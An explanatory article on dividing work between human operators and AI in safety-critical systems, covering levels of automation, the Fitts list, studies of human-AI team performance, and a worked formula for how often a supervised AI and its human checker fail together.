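# Dividing Responsibility Between Human Operators and AI in Safety-Critical Systems

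## What is divided between operator and machine, and how the division is described

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a system's work people do and which parts machines do. Engineers decide this when they design a power plant, an aircraft, a vehicle or medical equipment, after listing the functions the system needs to meet its goals, such as detecting a leak, closing a valve or holding an altitude. The subject belongs to human factors engineering, the study of how people work with technical systems. The best-known early text in the field is Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines each do better. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since reached tasks that designers used to leave to people without much discussion, so old decisions about who does what are open again.

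*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff that has not been peer reviewed, starts from two questions: does safety require complete automation, and can engineers achieve it? The answer to both is yes in very few cases, so most work is split between operator and machine.

Designers have traditionally divided work between operator and machine in one of three ways, which Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, takes from the engineer William Rouse. They assign each function to the more capable party, automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, or assign each function to whichever party costs less. Each method decides once who does what, but leaves open how long that division holds and what counts as doing a function.

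### Performing, deciding, supervising and answering

"The autopilot flies the aircraft" describes only part of the arrangement. The autopilot performs the function of moving the control surfaces to hold a course. The pilots keep authority over that function, since they may disconnect the autopilot or give it a different course. They also supervise it, watching whether it does the job properly and stepping in when it does not. The captain answers for the flight to the airline, morally to the passengers, and perhaps to a court, though how the law divides liability is a separate question.

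In a small manual system one person does all four, so the distinction is unnecessary. Automation separates them. By the early 1980s it had created a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", according to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983). Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that even highly automated systems such as electric power networks still need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them, and that the classic design approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which the machine cannot handle.

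Authority can be divided further, so that a pilot may have the right to overrule a manoeuvre but no say over when the automation switches on. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a North Carolina State University thesis, the right to decide when it switches on can belong to the operator, the computer, or both, in which case each suggests changes and approves the other's.

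The engineering literature does not always distinguish performing a function from being accountable for it. Inagaki calls an agent, human or machine, "responsible" for a function once the agent has received it, meaning that the agent performs it. A valve controller can be responsible in this sense, although it does not answer to an inquiry.

### Static and dynamic allocation

An allocation is static if it stays as the designers fixed it and dynamic if it changes while the system runs. Inagaki argues for dynamic allocation using two functions in an airliner: lateral navigation, which keeps the aircraft on its route over the ground, and vertical navigation, which manages its climb and descent.

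Pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during takeoff. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and give vertical navigation to the automation. In cruise they often hand over both, and during descent they may take either one back. If designers fixed this division permanently, there would be only four possible aircraft, none of which an airline could sensibly use: one with no navigation automation, one that always automates only the lateral function, one that always automates only the vertical function, and one that always automates both.

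Dynamic allocation can be unplanned. Inagaki describes a crew that has prepared for an automatic landing on Runway 01 when the controller sends them to Runway 19 because of strong south winds. Runway 19 lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so the pilots have to disconnect the autopilot and fly a manual approach over mountains, under time pressure. They take over because an automatic landing is no longer possible, not because they would fly the approach better than the machine at that moment. Inagaki considers this dynamic but not adaptive, because adaptive automation moves functions according to set criteria, such as the operator's workload.

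### Sharing and trading control

When both parties work on the same function at the same time, they share control. Inagaki, who takes the term from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, separates three ways of doing it:

- In extension, one party adds to what the other can do. Power steering extends the driver's strength. It also works in reverse: in some aircraft the pilot can add force to the controls when the autopilot's manoeuvre is too weak.
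- In relief, the machine lightens the load. A lane-keeping system reads the lane markers and applies some torque to the steering while the driver goes on steering.
- In partition, each party takes a different portion, as when the driver steers and the car controls the speed.

The operator and the machine trade control when they take turns. For example, the pilots and the autopilot trade lateral and vertical navigation from one flight phase to the next. Unlike sharing control, trading it requires deciding when to hand over, to whom, and who makes that decision.

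Whether an arrangement counts as partition depends on how finely the designer divides the functions. Steering by hand with automatic speed control is a partition if "driving" is one function, but an allocation of one function to each party if steering and speed control are separate. Similarly, the crew of the climbing airliner partitions navigation at that moment and trades its vertical part over the whole flight. Two analysts can therefore describe the same cockpit differently while agreeing on the facts, so it helps to ask which list of functions each one used.

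### The ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of how much the machine does came out of underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and manipulators at different degrees of automation and proposed the scale, which has ten levels. The table paraphrases the shorter version that Sheridan published in 1992, which Inagaki reprints.

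| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | To choose and to act |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | To choose and to act |
| 4 | Suggests one action | To take the suggestion or leave it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | To approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | To veto in time |
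| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | To learn of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | To ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | To hear of it, perhaps |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Up to level 5, the machine acts only with a person's consent, and Inagaki treats that person as the final authority. From level 6 upwards, the machine can act even if the person has not responded, which in his view breaks the principle that people must have the last word.

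The levels of automation most researchers recommend fall on both sides of that line. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed 123 sources, nearly all published after 1983, and found overwhelming support for a moderate level of automation, which they define as levels 5 and 6. Nearly all the papers on keeping people involved also held that the human should retain authority over decisions. Level 6 meets that condition only if a veto counts as authority, and a veto is of little use to an operator who is busy with something else when the time limit for using it begins.

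Their description of level 6 also differs from Sheridan's. In theirs, the automation acts, informs the operator and then allows time to intervene, whereas in Sheridan's that time comes before the action. The difference hardly matters for a valve that reopens in seconds but matters a great deal for a missile launch, so anyone who writes "level 6" into a specification should state which version they mean.

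According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted their scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as guidance for design.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A single level of automation for a whole system doesn't show how automation differs between parts of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, and designers can choose a level for each: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

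Inagaki illustrates the stages with examples from the cockpit. In acquisition, the machine may filter information as well as collect it. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell can stay silent until the aircraft reaches a certain height, for instance 400 feet, to avoid distracting the crew at a critical moment. In analysis, a terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and flight path with a stored map of the ground and colours the terrain red, amber or green by height. In decision, the collision avoidance system TCAS advises the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, so Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 for deciding.

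He puts it at level 4 for acting too, because TCAS cannot move the aircraft. One could also argue for level 1, since the pilots do all the flying. The scale is worded for choosing among actions, so it fits the other stages only loosely.

A system can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another for good reasons. In the 1990s, a committee of the National Research Council considered new air traffic control systems. According to Sheridan, whom Inagaki quotes, the committee wanted information acquisition and analysis to be highly automated, because radar and weather processing already were, but wanted human controllers to keep making the decisions, with automation limited to certain decision aids. Pilots carry out those decisions and hand most of that work to autopilots, so execution is also highly automated.

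An uneven profile also has drawbacks. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia. The ground proximity warning system correctly detected the danger but left the whole response to the pilots, who had only seconds to act. They pulled up at once but did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier for the descent. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to stow the brake automatically at maximum thrust could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting the brake and maximum thrust together.

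### High automation together with high human control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects to the scale itself. He calls it mind-limiting because a single line from "person" to "machine" implies that every increase in automation reduces human control. He instead puts human control and automation on separate axes, and recommends that designers often, though not always, aim for high levels of both. His example is the surgical robot, which is heavily automated and gives the surgeon finer control over an incision in a hard-to-reach organ.

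Other combinations of human control and automation are also useful. Airbags and pacemakers suit high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Piano playing suits high human control and low automation because people do it for the sake of playing. Clocks and mousetraps have little of either.

Shneiderman also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, the manual did not mention the software, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. In the terms used above, the pilots could not supervise a function they had never heard of, whatever formal authority they had. To prevent excessive human control, an interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear indicates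 that the plane is on the ground.

Shneiderman's axes overturn less of the older scheme than they seem to, because the 2000 model already sets a separate level of automation for each of four stages. It can describe a surgical robot, for example, as having a low level for deciding and a high level for acting. Shneiderman knows the four stages and replies that the underlying message is still that full automation is the goal. This is a fair complaint about how engineers have used the scale, and he quotes Sheridan's own surprise that people took the levels so seriously. But the trade-off between automation and human control is real for one decision at one moment, because if the computer decides and ignores the person, the person does not control that decision. Shneiderman's axes work best for describing a whole system, with its settings, displays and overrides, and the ten levels for describing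 one function at one stage.

AI systems add the question of whether the person or the machine initiates an action. Older automation acted on instructions, whereas Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes systems that can start an action on their own after interpreting a person's behaviour or the situation. He accepts them as possible collaborators, provided that people keep leadership and ultimate authority. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates altogether. Dickerson and colleagues distinguish adaptive automation from "agentic" AI, which pursues goals with some independence, by decision authority alone. An adaptive system may do all the preparatory work and still leave the decision to a person.

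### A ruptured steam generator tube

A steam generator tube rupture at a nuclear plant illustrates most of these terms. In a pressurised water reactor, hot radioactive water from the core runs through thousands of thin tubes inside the steam generators and boils clean water on the other side. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean side and can then reach the atmosphere. Benčik and Grgić (2014), in *RELAP5/MOD3.3 analysis of steam generator tube rupture (SGTR) accident for NPP Krško*, note that this accident, unlike other losses of coolant, requires the operator to act early to prevent a release.

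In the response Dickerson and colleagues describe, the protection system reads its sensors and will probably trip the reactor (shut down the chain reaction) by itself. If it fails, the operator trips the reactor by hand. The operator then follows written procedures to isolate the damaged generator, in quick succession stopping its main feedwater, closing the main steam isolation valve, closing the drain and blowdown valves, and sending auxiliary feedwater to the intact generators. Meanwhile, natural circulation carries heat away from the core without anyone operating it, because hot water rises and cooler water sinks.

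The table sets out one reading of this response in the four terms, with "answers" in the organisational sense.

| Function | Performs | Has authority | Supervises | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip the reactor | Protection system; operator as backup | Protection system to start it; operator to trip by hand | Operator | Plant's owner for the system, crew for the backup |
| Isolate the generator | Operator, through valves and pumps | Operator, within the procedure | Crew | Crew and those who wrote the procedure |
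| Cool the core | Natural circulation | Nobody over the flow itself | Operator or a monitoring system | Designers and maintenance staff, crew for the feedwater |

The automatic trip fits level 7, since the machine acts and then informs the operator. It belongs in Shneiderman's corner for rapid action. If the trip fails, the operator takes over the function, so control is traded in one direction. For isolation, instruments collect the data, and a person decides and gives the commands. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that automation could take over the procedural steps dynamically while the operator concentrates on harder decisions. The two would then share the response by partition, relieving the operator.

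Inagaki reports a simulation he published with Furukawa and Niwa in 2001 that compared levels of automation for the isolation steps. They took one substep of the tube-rupture procedure, shutting the coolant flow at a particular pipe, and broke it into tasks such as sending the command and checking the valve. They ran it many times at levels 5, 6 and 7, varying the reliability of operator and automation. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time and level 7 the lowest mental workload, so the best level depended on what the designers wanted to minimise. The operators were modelled, so the result is weak evidence of how a real crew would behave.

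The older vocabulary of ten levels fits cooling worst because it has only two parties. Dickerson and colleagues want designers to treat the plant's physical safety features as further parties to the allocation, and a rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted in October 2024 for advanced reactors would require applicants to do so. Dickerson and colleagues describe natural circulation somewhat inconsistently. In the tube-rupture example they call it an inherent characteristic, which needs no mechanism, but elsewhere they list it among the forces that engineered passive features rely on. The second description is safer to plan with because the flow needs open pipes and intact generators with water in them. Dickerson and colleagues also warn that a bypass valve left closed after maintenance could impair the flow, so they ask for allocation methods that trace errors from design and maintenance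 as well as from the control room.

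## Comparing what people and AI do well, function by function

Designers who divide work by competence estimate, before the system exists, how well a person and a machine would each perform each of its functions. Rouse called this comparison allocation. His other two strategies don't need this estimate. Leftover allocation automates whatever can be automated, and economic allocation assigns each function to the cheaper party.

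### What each strategy leaves the operator

Comparison allocation gives operators the functions that people perform better than AI. Inagaki points out that this advantage may not last through a shift, since operators tire and find some functions difficult under time pressure. Functions assigned one at a time may also not combine into a sensible job. For example, an operator might do all the diagnosis but none of the routine handling that would keep them familiar with the plant.

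Leftover allocation gives operators whatever tasks engineers could not automate. In a highly automated plant, these tend to be rare emergencies and odd jobs between machines. Each technical advance leaves operators fewer tasks, whether or not those tasks still make up a job. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, described automating as much as possible as the predominant view among engineers and wrote that many control engineers see the person as "a mere disturbance in the system".

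Economic allocation leaves operators the functions that cost more to automate than to staff. The division of functions therefore depends on wages and equipment prices, which don't indicate who would perform a function more safely. Inagaki objects that leftover and economic allocation both ignore human characteristics. Operators may be unsure whether they or the automation should handle a function, and neither method ensures that they will find the work satisfying.

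Only comparison allocation requires designers to find out what people can do. Most discussions of how to do so still start from the same list.

### The Fitts list

Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report for the US National Research Council as groundwork for a future air traffic control system. In it, he and nine co-authors listed 11 abilities, six in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines appeared to surpass people. The list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

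*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) shows that Fitts and his colleagues hedged the list more than its reputation suggests. They warned in their report that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and named cost, training and maintaining skills as further considerations. They also doubted that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. In 1962 Fitts called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

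Engineers went on using Fitts' list. According to a 1997 review cited by De Winter and Dodou, practitioners still relied on the list, or variants of it, more than on any other allocation technique. Dickerson and colleagues found that few papers published since 1983 refer to the list by name, but many divide work the way it does. Researchers also still run experiments prompted by the list. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), for example, studies a task in which a person and a robot divide the control of position and force.

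### The list against the AI of 2025 and 2026

The table gives the 11 entries and one reading of how far each still holds.

| Ability | Better party in 1951 | With the AI of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People | Depends on the sensor more than on the AI |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | Holds for some tasks only |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | In dispute |
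| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | People | No longer holds for storage; varies for recall |
| Reasoning inductively | People | No longer holds as a general claim |
| Exercising judgement | People | In dispute |
| Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly | Machines | Holds for conventional controllers |
| Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Holds for conventional automation |
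| Storing information briefly, then erasing it | Machines | Holds |
| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Machines | Holds for conventional programs |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Holds |

The entries that favour machines have held up best. Cummings puts the delay between a person's nerves and muscles at about half a second, whereas a flight computer can correct an error within microseconds. Self-driving mining trucks repeat a route so exactly that engineers have to program in some variation to keep them from wearing ruts into the road.

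Conventional machines perform routine functions consistently, but a large language model, a kind of AI that learns from text, may take seconds to answer and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The consistency of conventional machines is therefore not a reason to give a routine function to a language model.

Of the abilities credited to people, induction is the one where the comparison with machines has changed most clearly. According to the 1951 report, nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, that is, draw general conclusions from particular cases. Machine learning systems now do this routinely. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou listed chess, face recognition, lip-reading and basic knowledge questions as activities in which computers surpassed people under certain circumstances.

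It is harder to say whether people or AI are better at judgement. Dickerson and colleagues think AI now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. They also attribute the widespread preference for human decision-makers to AI's current inability to develop and exercise judgement and expertise. Much of the literature supporting that preference predates today's models, so it is weak evidence about them.

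More recently, in medicine, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) reports that AI systems now do well on tests of complex reasoning that doctors had thought only human experts could do. The article compares these tests to licensing examinations, which isolate the reasoning and do not reflect the breadth or depth of practice. Good results therefore support having an AI reason from a described case, but they do not show that it would notice what the description left out.

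Cummings sorted tasks in another way, by the kind of thinking they need and by how uncertain the situation is. She took three kinds from the engineer Jens Rasmussen:

- Skill-based tasks are practised until they are nearly automatic, such as holding an aircraft's heading, altitude and speed.
- Rule-based tasks consist of choosing and following a procedure, as when a warning light sends the pilots to the manual.
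- Knowledge-based tasks require a plan for a situation that no procedure quite covers.

She also added expertise, which people gain only by using their knowledge under very different conditions. In her scheme, machines are strongest at skills and people at expertise, and greater uncertainty favours giving a task to people. The ditching of US Airways flight 1549 in the Hudson River in 2009 shows people and machines working together. The captain judged the river a better choice than a nearby airport, while the flight computers trimmed the aircraft, calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted the pitch for landing.

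Some of her examples of what machines cannot do, such as a driverless car's difficulty with a traffic officer's gestures, describe the technology of 2014. Her conditions for automating a skill, low uncertainty and reliable sensors, have aged better. But uncertainty alone is not a reason to prefer a person. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447. The pilots could not cope with the resulting false information, and the aircraft crashed.

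### Better by what standard

Which party is better at a function also depends on how reliably it must be done. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, times skilled people on software tasks and then estimates the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate. On METR's original task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, but reached 80% only on tasks that take 27 minutes.

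These figures come from software work, and later models have surpassed them, so neither transfers to a control room. The gap between them still matters, because no plant owner would accept one failure in five at isolating a damaged steam generator. Anyone who claims that an AI is competent at that function has to give its success rate, which would need to be far above 80%, and the test conditions.

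Claims about people need the same detail, including how long they work and how much they have to do. Cummings cites research in which people struggled to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, so a pilot who holds a course precisely for ten minutes may not do so for six hours. Landry (2021), in *System Modeling to Identify Agent Functions in Complex Human-Integrated Systems*, cites experiments on how well air traffic controllers detect and resolve conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to come too close. Their performance dropped steeply above about 1.5 times the current traffic, or about twice the current traffic with substantial support from automation. Engineers were planning for two to three times as many aircraft, so a comparison made in current traffic would give the wrong answer for the planned load.

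Some functions are beyond human ability. Many modern fighter aircraft, for example, stay stable only because computers continuously correct them. Landry points out that the pilot cannot monitor this function either, and has to eject if the computers fail.

### Objections to ranking people against machines

The critics of the Fitts list mostly accept its facts. In 1963, Jordan called the facts in all the existing versions correct but thought it a mistake to use them to rank people against machines. He argued that once designers describe a person in the terms they use for a machine, they can replace the person with a machine, and they end up designing people out of the system. He considered people and machines complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

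Fitts had noticed the same difficulty a year earlier. He wrote that if we understand how a person performs a function, we have a model from which we should be able to build a machine that does it at least as well. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list also credits people with abilities, such as induction, that nobody can describe mechanically.

Machine learning has weakened both sides of this exchange. Engineers can now train a machine on examples of a function that nobody can describe exactly, so people no longer have to perform a function just because it is hard to describe. Jordan's contrast has also become less reliable, because a language model that can attempt almost any written task, but does not always give the same result, resembles his description of a person. People and AI may still complement each other, but designers have to check this for each system rather than infer it from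 general traits of humans and machines.

Sheridan's practical objection, made in 2002 and quoted by Inagaki, is that to use the list "one needs data that are context dependent", and such data are mostly unavailable. A designer may know that people are generally good at perceiving patterns without knowing whether a tired operator will spot a slow leak on a particular display at four in the morning. Sheridan would drop the comparison, keep the facts about what people and machines do best, and treat the two as complementary.

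In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods object to this comparison because automation transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. A designer who compares people and machines before automating a function is therefore testing the people in a job that automation will change. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and automation get along together, rather than who does what.

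Law firms provide a simple example, though their mistakes seldom affect physical safety. Fortune (2025) reported that junior lawyers at Quinn Emanuel used to spend days researching and writing memos for senior colleagues. Now an AI writes the drafts, which a lawyer at the firm considers generally better, and the juniors vet them. The firm compared people and AI at drafting, but it now needs its juniors to check drafts, and someone who drafts worse than the AI is not necessarily good at finding its mistakes.

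### Why designers still need a measured comparison

De Winter and Dodou's main complaint about theories of complementarity is that they don't explicitly answer the question of whether to automate a function. The theories are also hard to prove wrong, they argue, because they make few testable predictions.

Their own defence of the list is less convincing. They treat it as a scientific theory that explains how engineers have already allocated work, and they observe that engineers do automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to operators, as the list predicts. But many of those engineers knew the list or shared its assumptions. The match shows that the list describes what engineers do, but not that their choices were right.

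Landry divides the avoidance of failure into four functions: noticing that the system is heading for failure, correcting its course, noticing that the safety margin has become too small, and restoring the margin. Designers can then measure and compare how well people and automation perform each one. On a motorway, for example, they could compare how often a driver and a collision detector each recognise that the car is on course to hit the truck ahead.

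His calculation for the third function shows why such comparisons need checking. He assumes that a car is following a truck at 55 miles per hour, that both can brake equally hard, and that the driver takes one second to react. He concludes that the car needs a gap of at least 32.5 feet, but on those assumptions it needs about 81 feet, the distance it covers in one second at that speed. An automated system that kept only the smaller gap would hit the truck if the truck braked as hard as it could.

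Landry expects people to keep the two functions that concern the margin. A longer gap is safer but means the road can carry fewer vehicles, and he thinks automation would struggle to estimate how likely the truck is to brake sharply. That judgement about machines' abilities can go out of date, like the Fitts list.

Dekker and Woods's objection is a reason for designers to test the person and the machine together as well as separately. In the joint test, the person would do the job that automation would leave them.

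### What happened when people and AI worked together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that each reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 search results. Their 370 measured effects are expressed as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by how much the results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

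On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Much depended on which party that was. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments produced both results with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task:

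| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it in the wrong cases. The pooled data do not test this directly. The result must also depend on whether the person and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although researchers have put much effort into both.

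The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations showed a loss on decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They showed a gain on creative work such as writing or making images (g = 0.19), but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' business school, emphasized the potential of human-AI teams in creative tasks when it announced the publication. The result for decisions matters more for a control room, because operators there mostly choose among known actions, such as whether to trip the reactor.

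These averages don't predict how a particular crew would perform. The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, and many participants were students or people recruited online. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, although such tasks are some of the strongest reasons for combining the two.

The AI in these experiments is also several years old. More recently, BMJ Digital Health & AI reported that AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. That fits the earlier finding for tasks at which AI is better than people. If AI overtakes people at more functions, a design in which the AI advises and a person decides will more often do worse than the AI alone, at least on tests of average accuracy. Designers may still want a person to decide, for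 instance because rare and severe errors matter more than the average, but they should measure how much this lowers average accuracy. They could also have the AI decide most cases and pass on only those it is likely to get wrong.

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is what function allocation normally means. Vaccaro and colleagues think many of the decision tasks might have gone better if the AI had done only the parts at which it was clearly superior. The three experiments show a gain over whichever of the two did better alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which includes both a loss and a large gain.

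## How often an operator and an AI fail together

When an AI is good but not reliable enough to work alone, designers often have a person check its output. This helps if the person catches many of the AI's errors. It can also do harm, because the person will sometimes overrule the AI when it was right, and a very reliable AI produces far more correct outputs than errors.

### The failure rate of a supervised AI

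Three rates determine how often the pair fails:

- p is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong.
- q is the share of those errors that the person catches.
- f is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the person wrongly overrules.

The pair fails if the AI errs and the person misses it, which happens at a rate of p(1 − q). It also fails if the AI is right and the person overrules it, which happens at a rate of (1 − p)f. Together:

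**Failure rate of the pair = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)f**

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI gets one output in a thousand wrong (p = 0.001) and its supervisor catches nine errors in ten (q = 0.9). In a million outputs, the AI makes 1,000 errors and the supervisor misses 100 of them. If the supervisor also overrules 0.2% of the correct outputs (f = 0.002), that adds 1,998 failures. The pair then fails at a rate of about 0.0021, roughly twice the rate of the AI alone. If f is only 0.0005, the pair fails at a rate of about 0.0006, so the supervisor reduces failures.

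The pair fails as often as the AI alone when p(1 − q) + (1 − p)f = p. Solving for f gives a break-even value of pq/(1 − p), which is about 0.0009 here. For a reliable AI this is almost the same as pq, so it falls as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.0001, the same supervisor could wrongly overrule only about 9 correct outputs in 100,000 before the pair failed more often than the AI alone.

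The table varies q and f while keeping p at 0.001. All the numbers are illustrative.

| q | f | Missed AI errors | Wrong overrules | Pair fails at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 |

An f of 0.0009 is hard to achieve. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls and reported a T that was not there in 1.1% of cases. The researchers call this rate "extremely low", but it is about twelve times the break-even value. A plant operator has more reason to look twice before overruling an AI than a student has before pressing a button, and so may make fewer such errors, but the gap is wide.

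The formula also assumes that the supervisor checks every output and correctly fixes every error they catch. In practice, q is the probability of noticing an error multiplied by the probability of correcting it once noticed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food-benefit payments in the United States, models these steps separately, with the AI checking and a person correcting. When each step succeeds 80% of the time, the two together remove only 64% of the errors that the AI can detect.

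Finally, the formula gives every failure equal weight. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily costs money, while failing to shut it down in an emergency may kill people. If a missed AI error is ten times as bad as a wrong overrule, the break-even f rises tenfold to about 0.009, and even the supervisor with f = 0.002 is worth having. Designers therefore have to decide how bad each kind of failure is before judging whether a supervisor helps.

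### Automation bias

People tend to follow a machine's advice and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it lowers q.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The lower figure for each group is an estimate of q, and both are below the 0.5 at which the supervisor in the table stops being useful. These estimates may not carry over to a hospital, since the researchers made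 up the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong.

Other medical studies find a smaller effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays were 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong (9.6 points less for students). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis of only a few studies, in which wrong advice from decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

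Automation bias can lower f as well as q. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians were less likely to overrule it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who would have been wrong on their own adopted a correct answer 77% of the time, up from 34%, and those who would have been right resisted a wrong answer 35% of the time, down from 92%. These percentages only approximate q and f, because they leave out cases in which physician and model agreed.

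The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI that helps people review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when the defendant does not respond. The reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. Although the AI did better than unaided people on every legal requirement, the pair generally did better than either alone. In contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues found that on tasks at which the AI is better, the pair does worse on average than the AI alone. One possible reason for the difference is that a reviewer can check each requirement against the documents, whereas a radiologist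 has only the same image the AI saw.

What the AI shows the operator also affects how often they fail together. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways an AI can help people check facts. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, made them more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. The displays people relied on too much improved accuracy most when the AI was right and reduced it most when the AI was wrong. The comparison covered only cases where the AI was unsure, so it does not show what happens when an AI is confident and wrong.

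### Complacency

Automation bias concerns the advice a person receives, while complacency is the failure to watch a machine closely enough to notice when it has gone wrong.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of those consequences. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the system was.

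In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) programmed 16 malfunctions into every ten minutes, of which the automation caught either 14 or 9. People whose automation switched between these two levels soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Detection stayed low among people whose automation stayed at one level. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes to imitate a total failure, the constant-automation group improved but never caught up with the other group.

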